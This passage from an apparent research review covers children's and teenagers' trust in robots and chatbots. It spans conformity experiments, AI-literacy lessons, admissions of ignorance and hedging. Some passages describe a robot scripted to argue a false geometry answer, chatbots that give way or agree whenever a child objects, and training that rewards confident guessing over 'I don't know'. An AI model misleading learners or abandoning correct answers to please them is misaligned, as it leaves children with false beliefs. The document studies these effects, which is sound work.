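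The 74 percent is a share of the wrong answers, not of the children. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the two scores refer to the 12 trials with wrong robots, as the paper's statistics suggest. Children with robots were wrong 25 percent of the time. They gave the robots' answer on about 18.5 percent of trials (0.74 × 25) and the other wrong answer on 6.5 percent. Children alone were wrong 13 percent of the time, or 6.5 percent for each wrong line if they chose evenly between the two. On these assumptions, the robots added about 12 percentage points of errors, all matching the robots' answer. Children gave up a correct answer roughly one time in seven (12 out of 87), but they still contradicted all three robots on most trials.

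Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults, who worked alone, with three robots or with three people. The adults conformed to the people but not to the robots. The researchers did not test children with human peers, so the study cannot show whether children are especially susceptible to robots. They name this as a limitation, and such a condition is hard to run because several children would have to act convincingly as fellow participants. Children might conform even more to other children than to robots, in which case the study would mostly show that children conform more than adults do. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) note in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* that some other experiments found adults conforming to robots.

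### A robot that argues for a false solution

Snap, Crackle and Pop gave no reasons for their answers. González-Oliveras and colleagues studied what happens when a robot argues. In June 2024, 22 students from one Swedish upper secondary class, with an average age of 16.5, solved a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it from behind. This was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a human operator controlled what the robot said but could choose only from a set of prepared lines.

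The robot cooperated on the first two of the problem's three parts. In the third, students had to find an angle Y from an angle *a* of 32 degrees, using a theorem they had recently studied. The theorem gives Y = 2*a*, or 64 degrees, but the robot said that Y was 4*a*, or 128 degrees. By then, 21 of the 22 students had stated the right relation, named the theorem or done the calculation, and the remaining student did so during the argument that followed.

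Three students accepted the robot's answer as soon as it disagreed with them. The other 19 argued with it, but 11 of them came around to its solution, so only eight of the 22 still held the correct answer at the end. The robot had up to six arguments. Some were weak, such as that Y looked bigger than 2*a* or that it remembered the answer. Its best argument used a second angle in the diagram, *b*, which was equal to *a*. The robot said that Y was 2*a* + 2*b*, and therefore 4*a*. The second step is correct because the angles are equal, but *b* should not have been added at all, as one of the students who held out pointed out. Eight of the 11 who came around had said something that accepted the robot's position by its second challenge.

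The students who held out against the robot had rated themselves as better at math beforehand than those who gave in (0.72 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). They had also spent more of the time before the disagreement looking at the problem (92 percent against 81 percent), and they took longer to reply when the robot first contradicted them (an average of 3.7 seconds against 2.2). González-Oliveras and colleagues treat these as ideas to test in later research, which is sensible because the groups had only eight and eleven students.

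The experiment shows that teenagers talking to a robot can abandon a solution they have just justified, but without a control group, it does not show how much of this was due to the robot. The students might also have changed their answers if a classmate had made the same arguments, or if the robot had only asked whether they were sure. The researchers also say that the changed answers are not evidence of lasting belief. Students had to choose between their own solution and the robot's to finish the session, and some may have agreed just to be done.

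### When following the robot is a good bet

The same researchers, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, reported a follow-up in *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), which was published before the first study. Forty Swedish students, aged 17.7 on average, decided whether eight statements about electric circuits were true or false. This time the robot ran by itself, though not on a language model, and the experimenter left the room. Each student chose an answer on a screen, heard the robot's answer and arguments, and then gave a final answer. The robot was right about six statements and wrong about two, which the researchers had picked because students found them easiest on an earlier test.

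Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer 117 times. When the robot was wrong, they switched 34 times out of 45. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how switching affected their scores.

| | Correct before hearing the robot | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Six statements, robot right | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Two statements, robot wrong | 45 of 80 (56%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
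| All eight | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

Overall, the students gained by listening to the robot. When they disagreed with it, the robot was right 68 percent of the time (94 of 139), so switching to its answer was usually the better choice. They ended with 75 percent correct, the same score they would have had by always agreeing with the robot, so their own knowledge did not raise their score above the robot's. A student who followed the robot when it was right and resisted when it was wrong would have done better than either alone.

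Many students may have had little knowledge to contribute. They began at 56 percent correct on the two easy true-or-false statements, where guessing would get about 50 percent. If each student either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 10 of the 80 cases, and 35 of their 45 correct answers were lucky guesses. Giving up a lucky guess isn't a serious failure of judgment, so the geometry study, though smaller, is better evidence that students abandon things they know.

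Students' ability on the earlier test had no relation to how often they gave way to the machine, although this simple account predicts that stronger students would resist more. In the geometry study, the students who held out thought they were good at math, but the researchers did not test this separately. Confidence may protect students more than skill does, but the two studies differed in too many ways to settle the question.

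In both studies, students who used AI more also deferred to the machine more. On the two statements the robot got wrong, students with above-average experience of language models switched to its answer 71 percent more often than the rest. Fluent and mostly correct chatbots may teach students to defer to machines, or students who are inclined to defer may use chatbots more. The researchers also compared many characteristics in a small sample, so some differences would have appeared by chance.

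### Pressure to fit in or evidence

People conform for at least two reasons. They may want to be accepted (normative influence), or they may take others' answers as evidence about what is true (informational influence). A child who knows the robots are wrong but doesn't want to stand out needs some courage or a private way to answer, while a child who thinks the robots must know better needs a more accurate idea of how often they are right.

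Vollmer and colleagues call the children's conformity normative, meaning that the children yielded to pressure, because the right line was plain to see. They inferred this from the task and did not ask the children what they believed. The inference may be hasty, because children working alone picked the wrong line 13 percent of the time, so the right one was not always plain to them. Suppose a child thinks that each robot judges lines as well as she does, independently of the others, and that the answer is one of two lines. When all three robots contradict her, the odds that they are right are about 45 to 1 (0.87² / 0.13²). On these assumptions she should give in every time, and she would be responding to evidence rather than pressure. The children gave in far less often, so they must have trusted their eyes over the robots most of the time. But when they were unsure, the robots' answers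 may have decided their choice.

A simple way to separate the two reasons for conforming is to have people answer in private. Adults in Asch's experiments who wrote their answers down tended to resist the group. The Plymouth children answered aloud in front of three robots, which occasionally turned to look at them, and an adult, who treated the robots as participants. If children still gave the robots' answers when writing in private, that would point to informational influence.

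The circuits study came closer to this, because students entered their answers on a screen with no other person in the room. When they disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer 76 percent of the time on the easiest statements, 84 percent on those of medium difficulty and 95 percent on the hardest. People who treat the robot as evidence should switch more often on harder statements, since they rely on it more when they know less. However, the easiest statements were also the ones the robot got wrong, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

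Students also adopt wrong answers when there is nobody to please. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight math puzzles online, each with a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT-4o. The students were 18 or 19, legally adults, but the puzzles came from a contest for seventh and eighth graders. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong answers, and all but two adopted at least one. In one puzzle, ChatGPT calculated an object's weight as minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its conclusion.

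No robot looked at these students, so a wish to fit in is unlikely to explain why they accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. They may have thought ChatGPT was probably right, or wanted to save effort. Students who spent longer deciding were less likely to accept the wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41), which fits the second explanation, although people who can solve a puzzle may also take longer over it. As in the circuits study, many students had no better answer of their own. When they rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong answers, they found the right one only 22 times out of 69 (32 percent), compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options.

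### Whether they trust the machine less afterward

A mistake can make children trust a machine less only if they find out about it, and even then it may not. Older children in the word-guessing game became more skeptical of a partner that made errors, but participants in the Toledo study did not trust a source less after spotting its mistake.

The girls in the American workshops changed their minds more dramatically. Before they learned that some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, they struggled to think of drawbacks to it. Afterward, one asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions if it couldn't do a multiplication problem. The question was fair, but a multiplication error is weak evidence about medical answers, because a chatbot of that period could be bad at long multiplication and quite good at describing the symptoms of flu, or the reverse. Calibrated trust would mean learning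 which kinds of question it gets wrong. The girls' doubts also had limits, since some of them soon suggested using generative AI for therapy or for solving cancer. Solyst and colleagues did not give them a second set of answers to judge, so we don't know whether they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Before the session in the geometry study, the students the robot would later mislead and those who would resist it gave its mathematical knowledge the same average rating, 0.75 out of 1. Right after the argument, the misled students trusted the robot more, rating its knowledge higher than before, while those who had resisted rated it lower. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that the misled students were justifying their choice to themselves. About ten minutes later, before anyone had told the students that the robot was wrong, the two groups' ratings had moved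 closer together again (0.69 and 0.58), although that question was worded slightly differently.

Giving way to a machine once may make it easier to do so again. In the circuits study, students who switched to the robot's answer the first time they disagreed with it also switched in 94 percent of later disagreements, compared with 58 percent for students who had first kept their own answer. The first decision may have influenced the later ones, or some students may have been more deferential from the start.

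The students in that study never learned which answers were right. When asked afterward how often the robot had been correct, they gave an average rating equivalent to 78 percent; the true figure was 75 percent. Their overall trust was therefore well calibrated, but they still followed the robot in three-quarters of the disagreements in which it was wrong.

### What lessons about AI achieve

Many schools hope to reduce overtrust by teaching students how AI works. Puppart and Aru tested a very short lesson of this kind. They randomly assigned 19 of their students to read a text about how ChatGPT produces its answers, what it gets wrong and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The longer text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction 0.9 minutes.

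| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the larger one in the second row was. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better judges of it. Counting both kinds of answer, students who read the text responded appropriately 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those who did not. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general suspicion should also have reduced the adoption of wrong answers. It may have done so, since with so few students the true effect on wrong answers could plausibly lie anywhere between a drop of 27 percentage points and a rise of 13. The study is good evidence that a four-minute text is not enough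 to solve the problem, but weak evidence that it has no effect. Puppart and Aru mention an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, though it used a simulated AI system instead of a chatbot.

A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for students aged 13 to 15. The students learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. They then practiced in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information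 out of half the prompts without telling the students.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop did not seem to make students indiscriminately suspicious. Students who attended were about as willing as the others to accept a complete prompt, and their judgments of whether the chatbot's answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt was good. The largest change was in asking follow-up questions. Among workshop students who had accepted an incomplete prompt, those who asked more follow-up questions scored about five points higher out of 20 on their final answers. Students who had not attended saw no such benefit, and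 may not have known what to ask.

The gain in final scores was only about one point, and the comparison has weaknesses. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability, which the researchers did not measure. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is too soon to know whether the habits last.

The French study also tested something different from the others in this section. A bad prompt mostly produces a vague or incomplete answer, which a student can often see doesn't address her problem, whereas a confident false statement gives her no such clue. Clerc and colleagues say that the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources or deciding when not to use AI. Its students might have done no better than the Estonians if shown the same screenshots of ChatGPT's wrong puzzle answers, with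 no way to ask a follow-up question. To find out whether hands-on teaching reduces overtrust, researchers would need to give trained and untrained students a mixture of true and false answers, preferably several months after the training, and count how often each group accepts false answers and rejects true ones.

Watching what students do would also be necessary. Before the science problems, all the French students filled in one questionnaire about their trust in ChatGPT and its usefulness, and another about their own habits of thinking. The total score for attitudes to AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their final scores, and neither questionnaire reliably predicted whether they would question a bad prompt or a poor answer. The Estonian students who read the full text said they had learned more about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its correct answers.

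## What children make of a machine that says it does not know

Machines would leave children fewer mistakes to catch if they deferred on questions they cannot answer well. A machine can defer by saying it does not know, sending the child to a person who would know, or giving way when the child contradicts it. Researchers have studied admissions of ignorance much more than the other two. Until about age eight, children tend to think less of an informant for saying "I don't know", even when nobody could know the answer, and they judge people and machines alike in this respect.

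### Experts who admit ignorance

Nobody knows exactly how many leaves there are in Yellowstone National Park, so an expert who gives an exact figure is a worse source than one who says it is impossible to know. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, called such an admission "virtuous ignorance" and tested when children start to value it. They showed just over a hundred children, from kindergarten to sixth grade, pairs of silhouettes representing people who claimed to be experts. One expert answered each question with the word "exactly" and a number. The other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." The children then chose which expert they thought was better.

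Half of the 16 questions had answers that anyone could find by counting, such as the number of keys on a piano. For these questions, children of all ages mostly chose the expert who gave the number. The table shows how often they chose the expert who admitted not knowing when the question was impossible to answer.

| Group | Average age | Chose the expert who said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5.6 | 28% |
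| First grade | 6.5 | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 8.2 | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 10.5 | 74% |
| Adults | 38.6 | 90% |

The journal version, *The better part of not knowing* (2016), adds an experiment with predictions about the future, which gave similar results.

Kominsky and colleagues tested whether younger children realize that such questions are impossible. They asked 55 children aged five to eight to show how hard it would be to find out similar facts by touching a line that ran from "easy" to "hard". On average, five- and six-year-olds put the impossible facts 62 percent of the way along the line and the countable ones 41 percent. Yet in the next task they chose the expert who admitted ignorance on only 24 percent of the impossible questions. The researchers concluded that young children can tell which facts are impossible to find out but cannot yet use this to reject a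 confident expert.

That may credit the children with too much. Kominsky and colleagues did find that, once they allowed for age, people who rated the facts as harder were no more likely to choose the honest expert. But the rating line ended at "hard", not "impossible", so even a five-year-old who put counting grass at the very end could reasonably think that an expert had done it.

### Confidence and whether it is justified

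Young children also respect confident speakers when the question can be answered. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney, Small and colleagues, 2011), five- and six-year-olds and adults judged informants who differed in confidence and accuracy. Both groups took confidence and accuracy into account, but only the adults considered calibration, or how well a person's confidence predicts whether she is right. Adults stopped believing people who had been confident and wrong, and turned to more cautious ones, but children did not. Adults also found it harder to use calibration while doing another task, so children may struggle partly because they have to keep track of two things at once.

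Other experiments have given mixed results. Birch and colleagues (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, found that children of about five were less likely to favor a confident person if she had lacked the information to justify her confidence. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, had people predict, with varying certainty, which of two blocks would make a machine play music. The results then favored the other block. Adults afterward gave more credit to someone who had admitted to guessing. Four-year-olds took the mistake into account but not the admission, and three-year-olds hardly kept track of accuracy.

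Preschoolers also do not hold a person's ignorance against them on every subject. In *Preschoolers’ Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019) showed 41 children aged three and four one woman who said she did not know what a ball, a cup and a shoe were called, and another who only exchanged greetings. The children then chose the ignorant woman on 32 percent of questions about the names of new objects, but on about half of the questions about what new objects were for. They also gave the two women equal numbers of stickers and were about equally likely to say that either one knew more. In an earlier experiment by Kushnir and Koenig, each child met only one informant, and children would learn new things from someone who had admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been wrong.

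These children never preferred the woman who had admitted ignorance, so they were not counting the admission in her favor. But she probably lost much less of their trust than she would have by misnaming the objects. If the same holds for machines, a voice assistant that says it does not know a word should lose some of children's trust about words but keep most of it about everything else.

### Smart speakers that admit ignorance

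Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025), in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, adapted the experiment on virtuous ignorance to machines. In 2023 and 2024 they tested 124 American children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents online. The experimenter explained that a smart speaker searches the internet for answers and says them out loud. For each of 12 questions, participants then saw a new pair of smart speakers and picked the better one. One speaker in each pair gave an exact answer, and the other always said that it did not know because nobody could answer the question precisely. Both spoke in an automated female voice.

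| Kind of question | Number asked | Example | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable number | 2 | Keys on a piano | 88 |
| Current fact | 2 | Most popular household pet this year | A dog |
| Uncountable number | 4 | Blades of grass that sprouted in New York State last year | 537,454,265,729,986,534 |
| Future event | 4 | Most popular boys' name three years from now | Blaise |

Younger children were more likely than older children to choose the device that gave exact answers. From about age 8, most children chose the device that said it did not know when the question was about future events, but they did not do so consistently for quantities that cannot be counted until about age 10. Parents preferred this device for both kinds of question and did not reliably distinguish between them. When the answer was knowable, children chose the device that said it did not know less than a quarter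 of the time.

The figure for the grass works out to nearly four million blades per square meter of the state, so an adult could reject it without considering how anyone would count them. A six-year-old can't make that check, and may think the device is especially well informed because the number is so long.

The change happens at about the same age overall as with human experts, but in a different order. Children accepted a person's ignorance about numbers earlier than a person's ignorance about the future. With smart speakers, the order was reversed. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a computer to be extremely good at counting and calculating but no better than a person at foreseeing events. This is plausible, but the comparison is between separate studies, done about a decade apart with different children and some different questions.

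It also seems to conflict with Girouard and Gelman's observation that by age seven, children often prefer technology to people even for predictions about the future. But the choices were different, so a child might trust a device's prediction over her teacher's and still prefer a device that declines to predict.

Children who already used smart speakers were more likely to favor exact answers to impossible questions, especially at older ages. This is surprising, since they must have heard their own devices fail to answer. The researchers suggest that these children may have used the devices as calculators or homework aids and come to expect a number. But both estimates they report for this result lie outside their own confidence intervals, so some of the figures must be wrong and the finding needs checking.

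When asked a knowable question, such as how many keys a piano has, the ignorant device said that it did not know and that the question could not be answered precisely. The second claim is false. Children who rejected the device may have been rejecting that claim, so the experiment does not show how they would judge a device that truthfully said it had not found an answer.

Giving a reason probably helped the device on the impossible questions. Kominsky and colleagues, whose study had experts use the same wording, expected children and adults to be less impressed by a bare "I don't know", because someone who knows nothing about leaves could say that too. Real smart speakers often give no reason. In studies reviewed by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, young children find this frustrating and rephrase their questions to get a better response, while older children are more willing to change the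 subject or ask something else. Rephrasing is sensible when the device has misheard, but a child who cannot tell a mishearing from a real limit will keep rephrasing a question that has no answer.

### Why an exact answer is attractive

Children's preference for informative speakers may explain why a made-up number appeals to them. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children assumed that people who said more knew more. An exact number is more informative than "I don't know" because it rules out every other number. But when another group of children in the same research heard an informative speaker make obviously wrong claims, they preferred a speaker who said true but empty things like "a dibleur is a dibleur". So children have trouble with the grass question because they cannot tell that the number is wrong.

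This preference could leave children with more false beliefs. Suppose two chatbots can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 20, one guesses and gets 5 right, while the other says it does not know. A child who believes everything the guessing chatbot says would gain five more true beliefs than she would from the other chatbot, but also 15 false ones.

Anyone who counts only right answers will prefer an informant that guesses to one that admits it does not know. Developers have partly judged chatbots this way. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes work by OpenAI researchers who found that chatbots in training got the same score for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so a guess could never score worse than admitting ignorance. Five-year-olds may judge such admissions more harshly than this scoring does, since they often rated an impossible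 answer above an honest "I don't know."

### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

A machine can also answer while expressing doubt. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people learning science and technology from a chatbot that made errors. People adopted fewer wrong answers from a version that expressed uncertainty about everything it said, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped people notice logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

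The participants were probably adults. *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes the wider project as research on adult learners. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) states that the team's previous experiment had 177 participants, including college students, who reported a chatbot's errors only about 15 percent of the time. The newer study was also a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups may have contributed to its results.

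The mixed effects on learning make sense, because constant doubt does not help learners decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it hedges on all of them, the hedging does not help a learner find the 20 wrong ones. If it hedges on only 30, including 15 of the wrong ones, its hedged answers are right half the time and its unhedged answers 93 percent of the time (65 out of 70). A learner could then check only the hedged answers. With constant hedging, she can only trust every answer a little less, and some learners will stop using the chatbot. Li and colleagues say that designers need to make the signal of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

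Even an appropriate hedge can mislead a listener who interprets it differently. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for things about 80 percent probable, while people take it to mean about 65 percent. The gap could well be wider for a seven-year-old who is still learning what such words mean.

*Does your robot know?* (Beelen, Velner and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robot for 10- to 12-year-olds that would monitor how much a child trusted it, perhaps from her voice, and express uncertainty if she trusted it too much. In the paper's example, a child asks about the Earth and what it looks like. Expressing uncertainty would be a mistake if the robot's answer was right. The child would hear doubt about a well-established fact because she trusted the robot, and could reasonably conclude that nobody is sure what the Earth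 looks like. Hedging to manage trust would also make the robot's hedges less useful when it really is unsure.

Lowering children's trust in a robot may not lower their belief in its answers. In a pilot, Beelen and colleagues introduced a child to a robot that spoke in a flat voice and gave wrong answers. The child said that they did not trust the robot, but also that "if the robot says so, it must be true". This was only one child, and children often try to please interviewers. Beelen and colleagues consider it an open question how best to make children more critical.

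### How confident children make their own chatbots

Ozturk and colleagues, in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 students build 119 chatbots in workshops and set, among other things, a slider for each chatbot's confidence. On low, the chatbot said things like "I'm not sure, but", on medium it suggested checking the answer, and on high it stated answers flatly. Another slider, for transparency, controlled how openly the chatbot explained its limits. The table gives the average final settings, where 1 is low and 3 is high.

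| | Grades 2 and 3 | Ages 10 to 13 | Ages 14 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chatbots | 44 | 58 | 17 |
| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

Students aged 10 to 13 chose significantly more confidence and significantly less transparency than those aged 14 to 18, even though their workshop had covered chatbots' tendency to make things up. When a student's design was vague, the software also secretly replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so students could see for themselves that a fluent answer might be wrong.

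Some of the younger group had built chatbots that gave wrong answers for fun. One student had turned the confidence "way up" on such a chatbot but set it to medium on a serious one so that it would accept correction. The joke chatbots do not explain the age difference, because it was larger among chatbots made for schoolwork (2.69 against 2.13).

The difference may not be due to age. The younger students attended a two-day summer camp, while the older ones took a six-week online course and had more time to think about what they had learned. Twenty-four students made the 58 chatbots in the middle column, but Ozturk and colleagues treated the chatbots as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Students also left most sliders unchanged after first setting them. Ozturk and colleagues call the age comparisons exploratory. A child who gives her chatbot a confident voice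 may also be thinking about how a chatbot should sound, and may be no more inclined to believe a confident one.

### Whether children act on a deferral

An admission of ignorance is most useful if it affects what the child does next. She might go to the person the machine recommends, leave the question open, or become more cautious about what she tells others. She might also ask another machine. None of the experiments described so far followed children after a machine had declined to answer, so the evidence is indirect.

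When a machine does not know an answer, referring the child to someone who does has a fair chance of working in principle. *Learning Who Knows What* describes research in which preschoolers were better at identifying the more accurate of two informants when a third person described them than when the children had to judge from the informants' behavior. But the child has to believe that whoever makes the recommendation is knowledgeable, and the machine has just admitted that it is not. The preschoolers who kept trusting an ignorant woman about what objects were for suggest that a child may follow the referral anyway. She may accept that a chatbot knows nothing about rashes and still believe it when it says that a doctor does.

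Children probably follow some referrals more readily than others. Murugavel and Girouard found that nearly all 7- to 14-year-olds preferred a doctor to a chatbot for questions about their own health, so a referral to a doctor would fit what they already thought. But in Uppsala, six- and eight-year-olds preferred ChatGPT to their parents for about 70 percent of questions about what other people think and feel. If a chatbot answered such a question with "ask your mother", it would be sending the child to someone she had just chosen not to ask, and designers who rely on referrals to parents are assuming that she would go anyway.

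An experiment could test this with children of about 6 and 10, the ages on either side of the change in how children judge "I don't know". Each child would ask a scripted chatbot questions about their school, some that only a long-serving teacher could answer and some that nobody could. One group would hear a confident answer, a second "I don't know", and a third "I don't know, but the teacher next door might." A fourth group would get no reply. The experimenter would then leave the child for a few minutes, with a second chatbot on the table and the teacher next door, and record which one the child asked.

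Afterward, a younger child or a puppet would ask each participant the same questions. She could pass on an answer, say she did not know, or add a doubt of her own. The group that heard no reply is needed for comparison, since a child may say "I don't know" only because nobody has told her anything. A few days later, someone else would ask her new questions, some of them impossible to answer. If the children who had heard the chatbot admit ignorance were more willing than the others to say that nobody could know the answers to these new questions, they would have learned something general about such questions. If they were more willing only on the original questions, they would just be repeating what they had heard.

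The experiment would need about 93 children in each group, or about 740 for four groups at each of two ages, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share who go to the teacher. It would need fewer if each child made several choices. To find out whether children respond differently to a machine's deferral than to a person's, researchers would have to repeat most of the conditions with a human informant, which would nearly double the number of children.

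### A machine that always gives way

An honest admission of ignorance depends on the question, so a child can learn from it that nobody can count the blades of grass, or that a doctor would know better. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever she objects may seem just as modest, but she learns nothing about the question from the change, because the chatbot would have made it whether she was right or wrong.

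The Swedish circuits experiment in the previous section suggests how much students could lose if a machine always gave way. By mostly switching to the robot's answers when they disagreed with it, students raised their scores from 60 to 75 percent. If the robot had always given way and they had kept their own answers, they would have stayed at 60 percent. The geometry robot argued for a false answer, so it would have done less harm by giving way. Giving way helps only when the child is right, but a machine that always does it will also give way when the child is wrong.

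A robot that always yields also gives the student false reassurance. In the circuits experiment, the student was right in 45 of the 139 disagreements, or 32 percent, so she would be right only 32 percent of the time when such a robot yielded. A robot that yielded in 80 percent of the cases where she was right and 10 percent of those where she was wrong would yield about 45 times, and she would be right in 36 of them, or roughly 80 percent. Only the second robot's yielding would give her good reason to feel more confident.

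The software that students used to build chatbots included a slider for assertiveness. At the low end, the chatbot deferred to the user, and at the high end, it kept its position unless the user showed it a source that contradicted it. The age groups did not differ significantly in how assertive they made their chatbots. One high school student found that with confidence and assertiveness both turned up, the chatbot was "stubborn" when told that it was wrong, but with both in the middle, it accepted the correction. The student already knew the right answer, so a chatbot that always yielded would have worked well here, but it would also yield when a child objected to a correct answer.

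A chatbot that abandons a correct answer when a child objects can also appear to be honestly correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew made a factual error. Users' beliefs improved equally whether Drew, a webpage or another chatbot corrected it, but Drew kept its credibility only when it made the correction itself. If children react in the same way, a chatbot that says "you're right, I made a mistake" could keep or even gain their trust each time it abandons a correct answer. Within a single conversation, a child who believes she is right cannot tell this from a real correction unless she deliberately objects to an answer she knows is correct and sees whether the chatbot changes it.

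In a pilot described in ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (2026), researchers in Australia had children aged six to nine talk to one voice chatbot designed to "always agree" and another designed to be "careful". The children then suggested better ways for chatbots to respond. The centre has not yet reported which chatbot the children trusted more.

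## Whether children take over a machine's moral judgments and attitudes

A chatbot that always agrees will also agree with a child who says her brother deserved to be hit. This matters more if children adopt a machine's moral judgments as readily as its names for things. Children may well ask a chatbot moral questions, since six- and eight-year-olds in Uppsala preferred ChatGPT to their parents for questions about what other people think and feel. In a few small experiments, children changed their answers about right and wrong after hearing a machine's answers, or partly copied a robot's persistence or generosity. Researchers have hardly ever checked whether such changes last.

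### Repeating a judgment, believing it and acting on it

Suppose a talking doll tells a six-year-old that teasing is fine. If an adult asks her about teasing while the doll is present, she may repeat its answer just to get along with it. If she believes the doll, she should give the same answer when it is gone, and she should also judge name-calling less harshly, even though the doll never mentioned it. If she applies the belief to people, she may tease a classmate the next week, or not object when somebody else does. But many children who never thought teasing was fine still do it, so behavior alone doesn't reveal what a child believes.

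Experimenters can tell these possibilities apart by changing who is listening, what they ask and when they ask it. Lee and Song (2024) changed who was listening in *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, a study with human informants. Thirty children aged three looked at pictures of kind acts, said whether the acts were acceptable, and then heard a group of informants give counterintuitive opinions. The children were more likely to change their answers to match the group when observers were present. The observers never gave an opinion, so they gave the children no reason to think that kindness is wrong, and some of the children probably changed only what they said. The children who conformed to robots about the lengths of lines in the study by Vollmer and colleagues may also have changed only what they said, since they answered aloud in front of the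 robots.

### Moral rules and conventions

Some rules, such as sitting during story time, exist only because people have agreed on them, and another daycare may let children stand. Psychologists call these rules conventions and distinguish them from moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, which concern harm, fairness and rights. A teacher can abolish the rule about sitting, but hitting would still hurt even if she allowed it. Children understand much of this early. Three- and four-year-olds think breaking a moral rule deserves more severe punishment than breaking a convention. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds objected when anyone broke a moral rule, but objected to a broken convention only when the person who broke it belonged to their own group.

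It makes more sense to take someone's word about a convention than about a moral rule. Someone who says that children may wear costumes to daycare might know the rules there, so a child may have good reason to change her answer. But nobody can know that hitting is fine by knowing a daycare's rules. Roughly in line with this, Elizabeth Kim and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers gave in to peer pressure on both kinds of question, but especially on conventions.

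### A doll that says hitting is OK

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking doll could change children's judgments about moral rules or social conventions. A tablet asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five actions were "OK or not OK". Two broke moral rules (teasing and hitting another child) and three broke conventions (taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare).

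The children first answered the questions alone. Twelve of them then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. Another 14 played with an adult, who acted silly and lost at least half of the games. When the tablet repeated the questions, the doll or the adult said all five things were OK before the child gave a final answer, but did not argue if the child disagreed. The remaining 14 children, the control group, answered both times without a partner.

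Williams and colleagues counted how often children changed an answer from "not OK" to "OK". Across the three groups, they did so on 31 percent of the questions about conventions and 15 percent of the moral ones. The table uses p-values to compare each partner's influence with the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the partner had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below .05.

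| Questions | Adult against control | Doll against control |
|---|---|---|
| All five | .004 | .048 |
| Conventions | .012 | .142 |
| Moral rules | .208 | .033 |

The adult significantly changed children's answers about conventions but not about moral rules, while the doll did the reverse. This surprised Williams and colleagues, who had expected the doll to influence children in the same way as the adult, but less.

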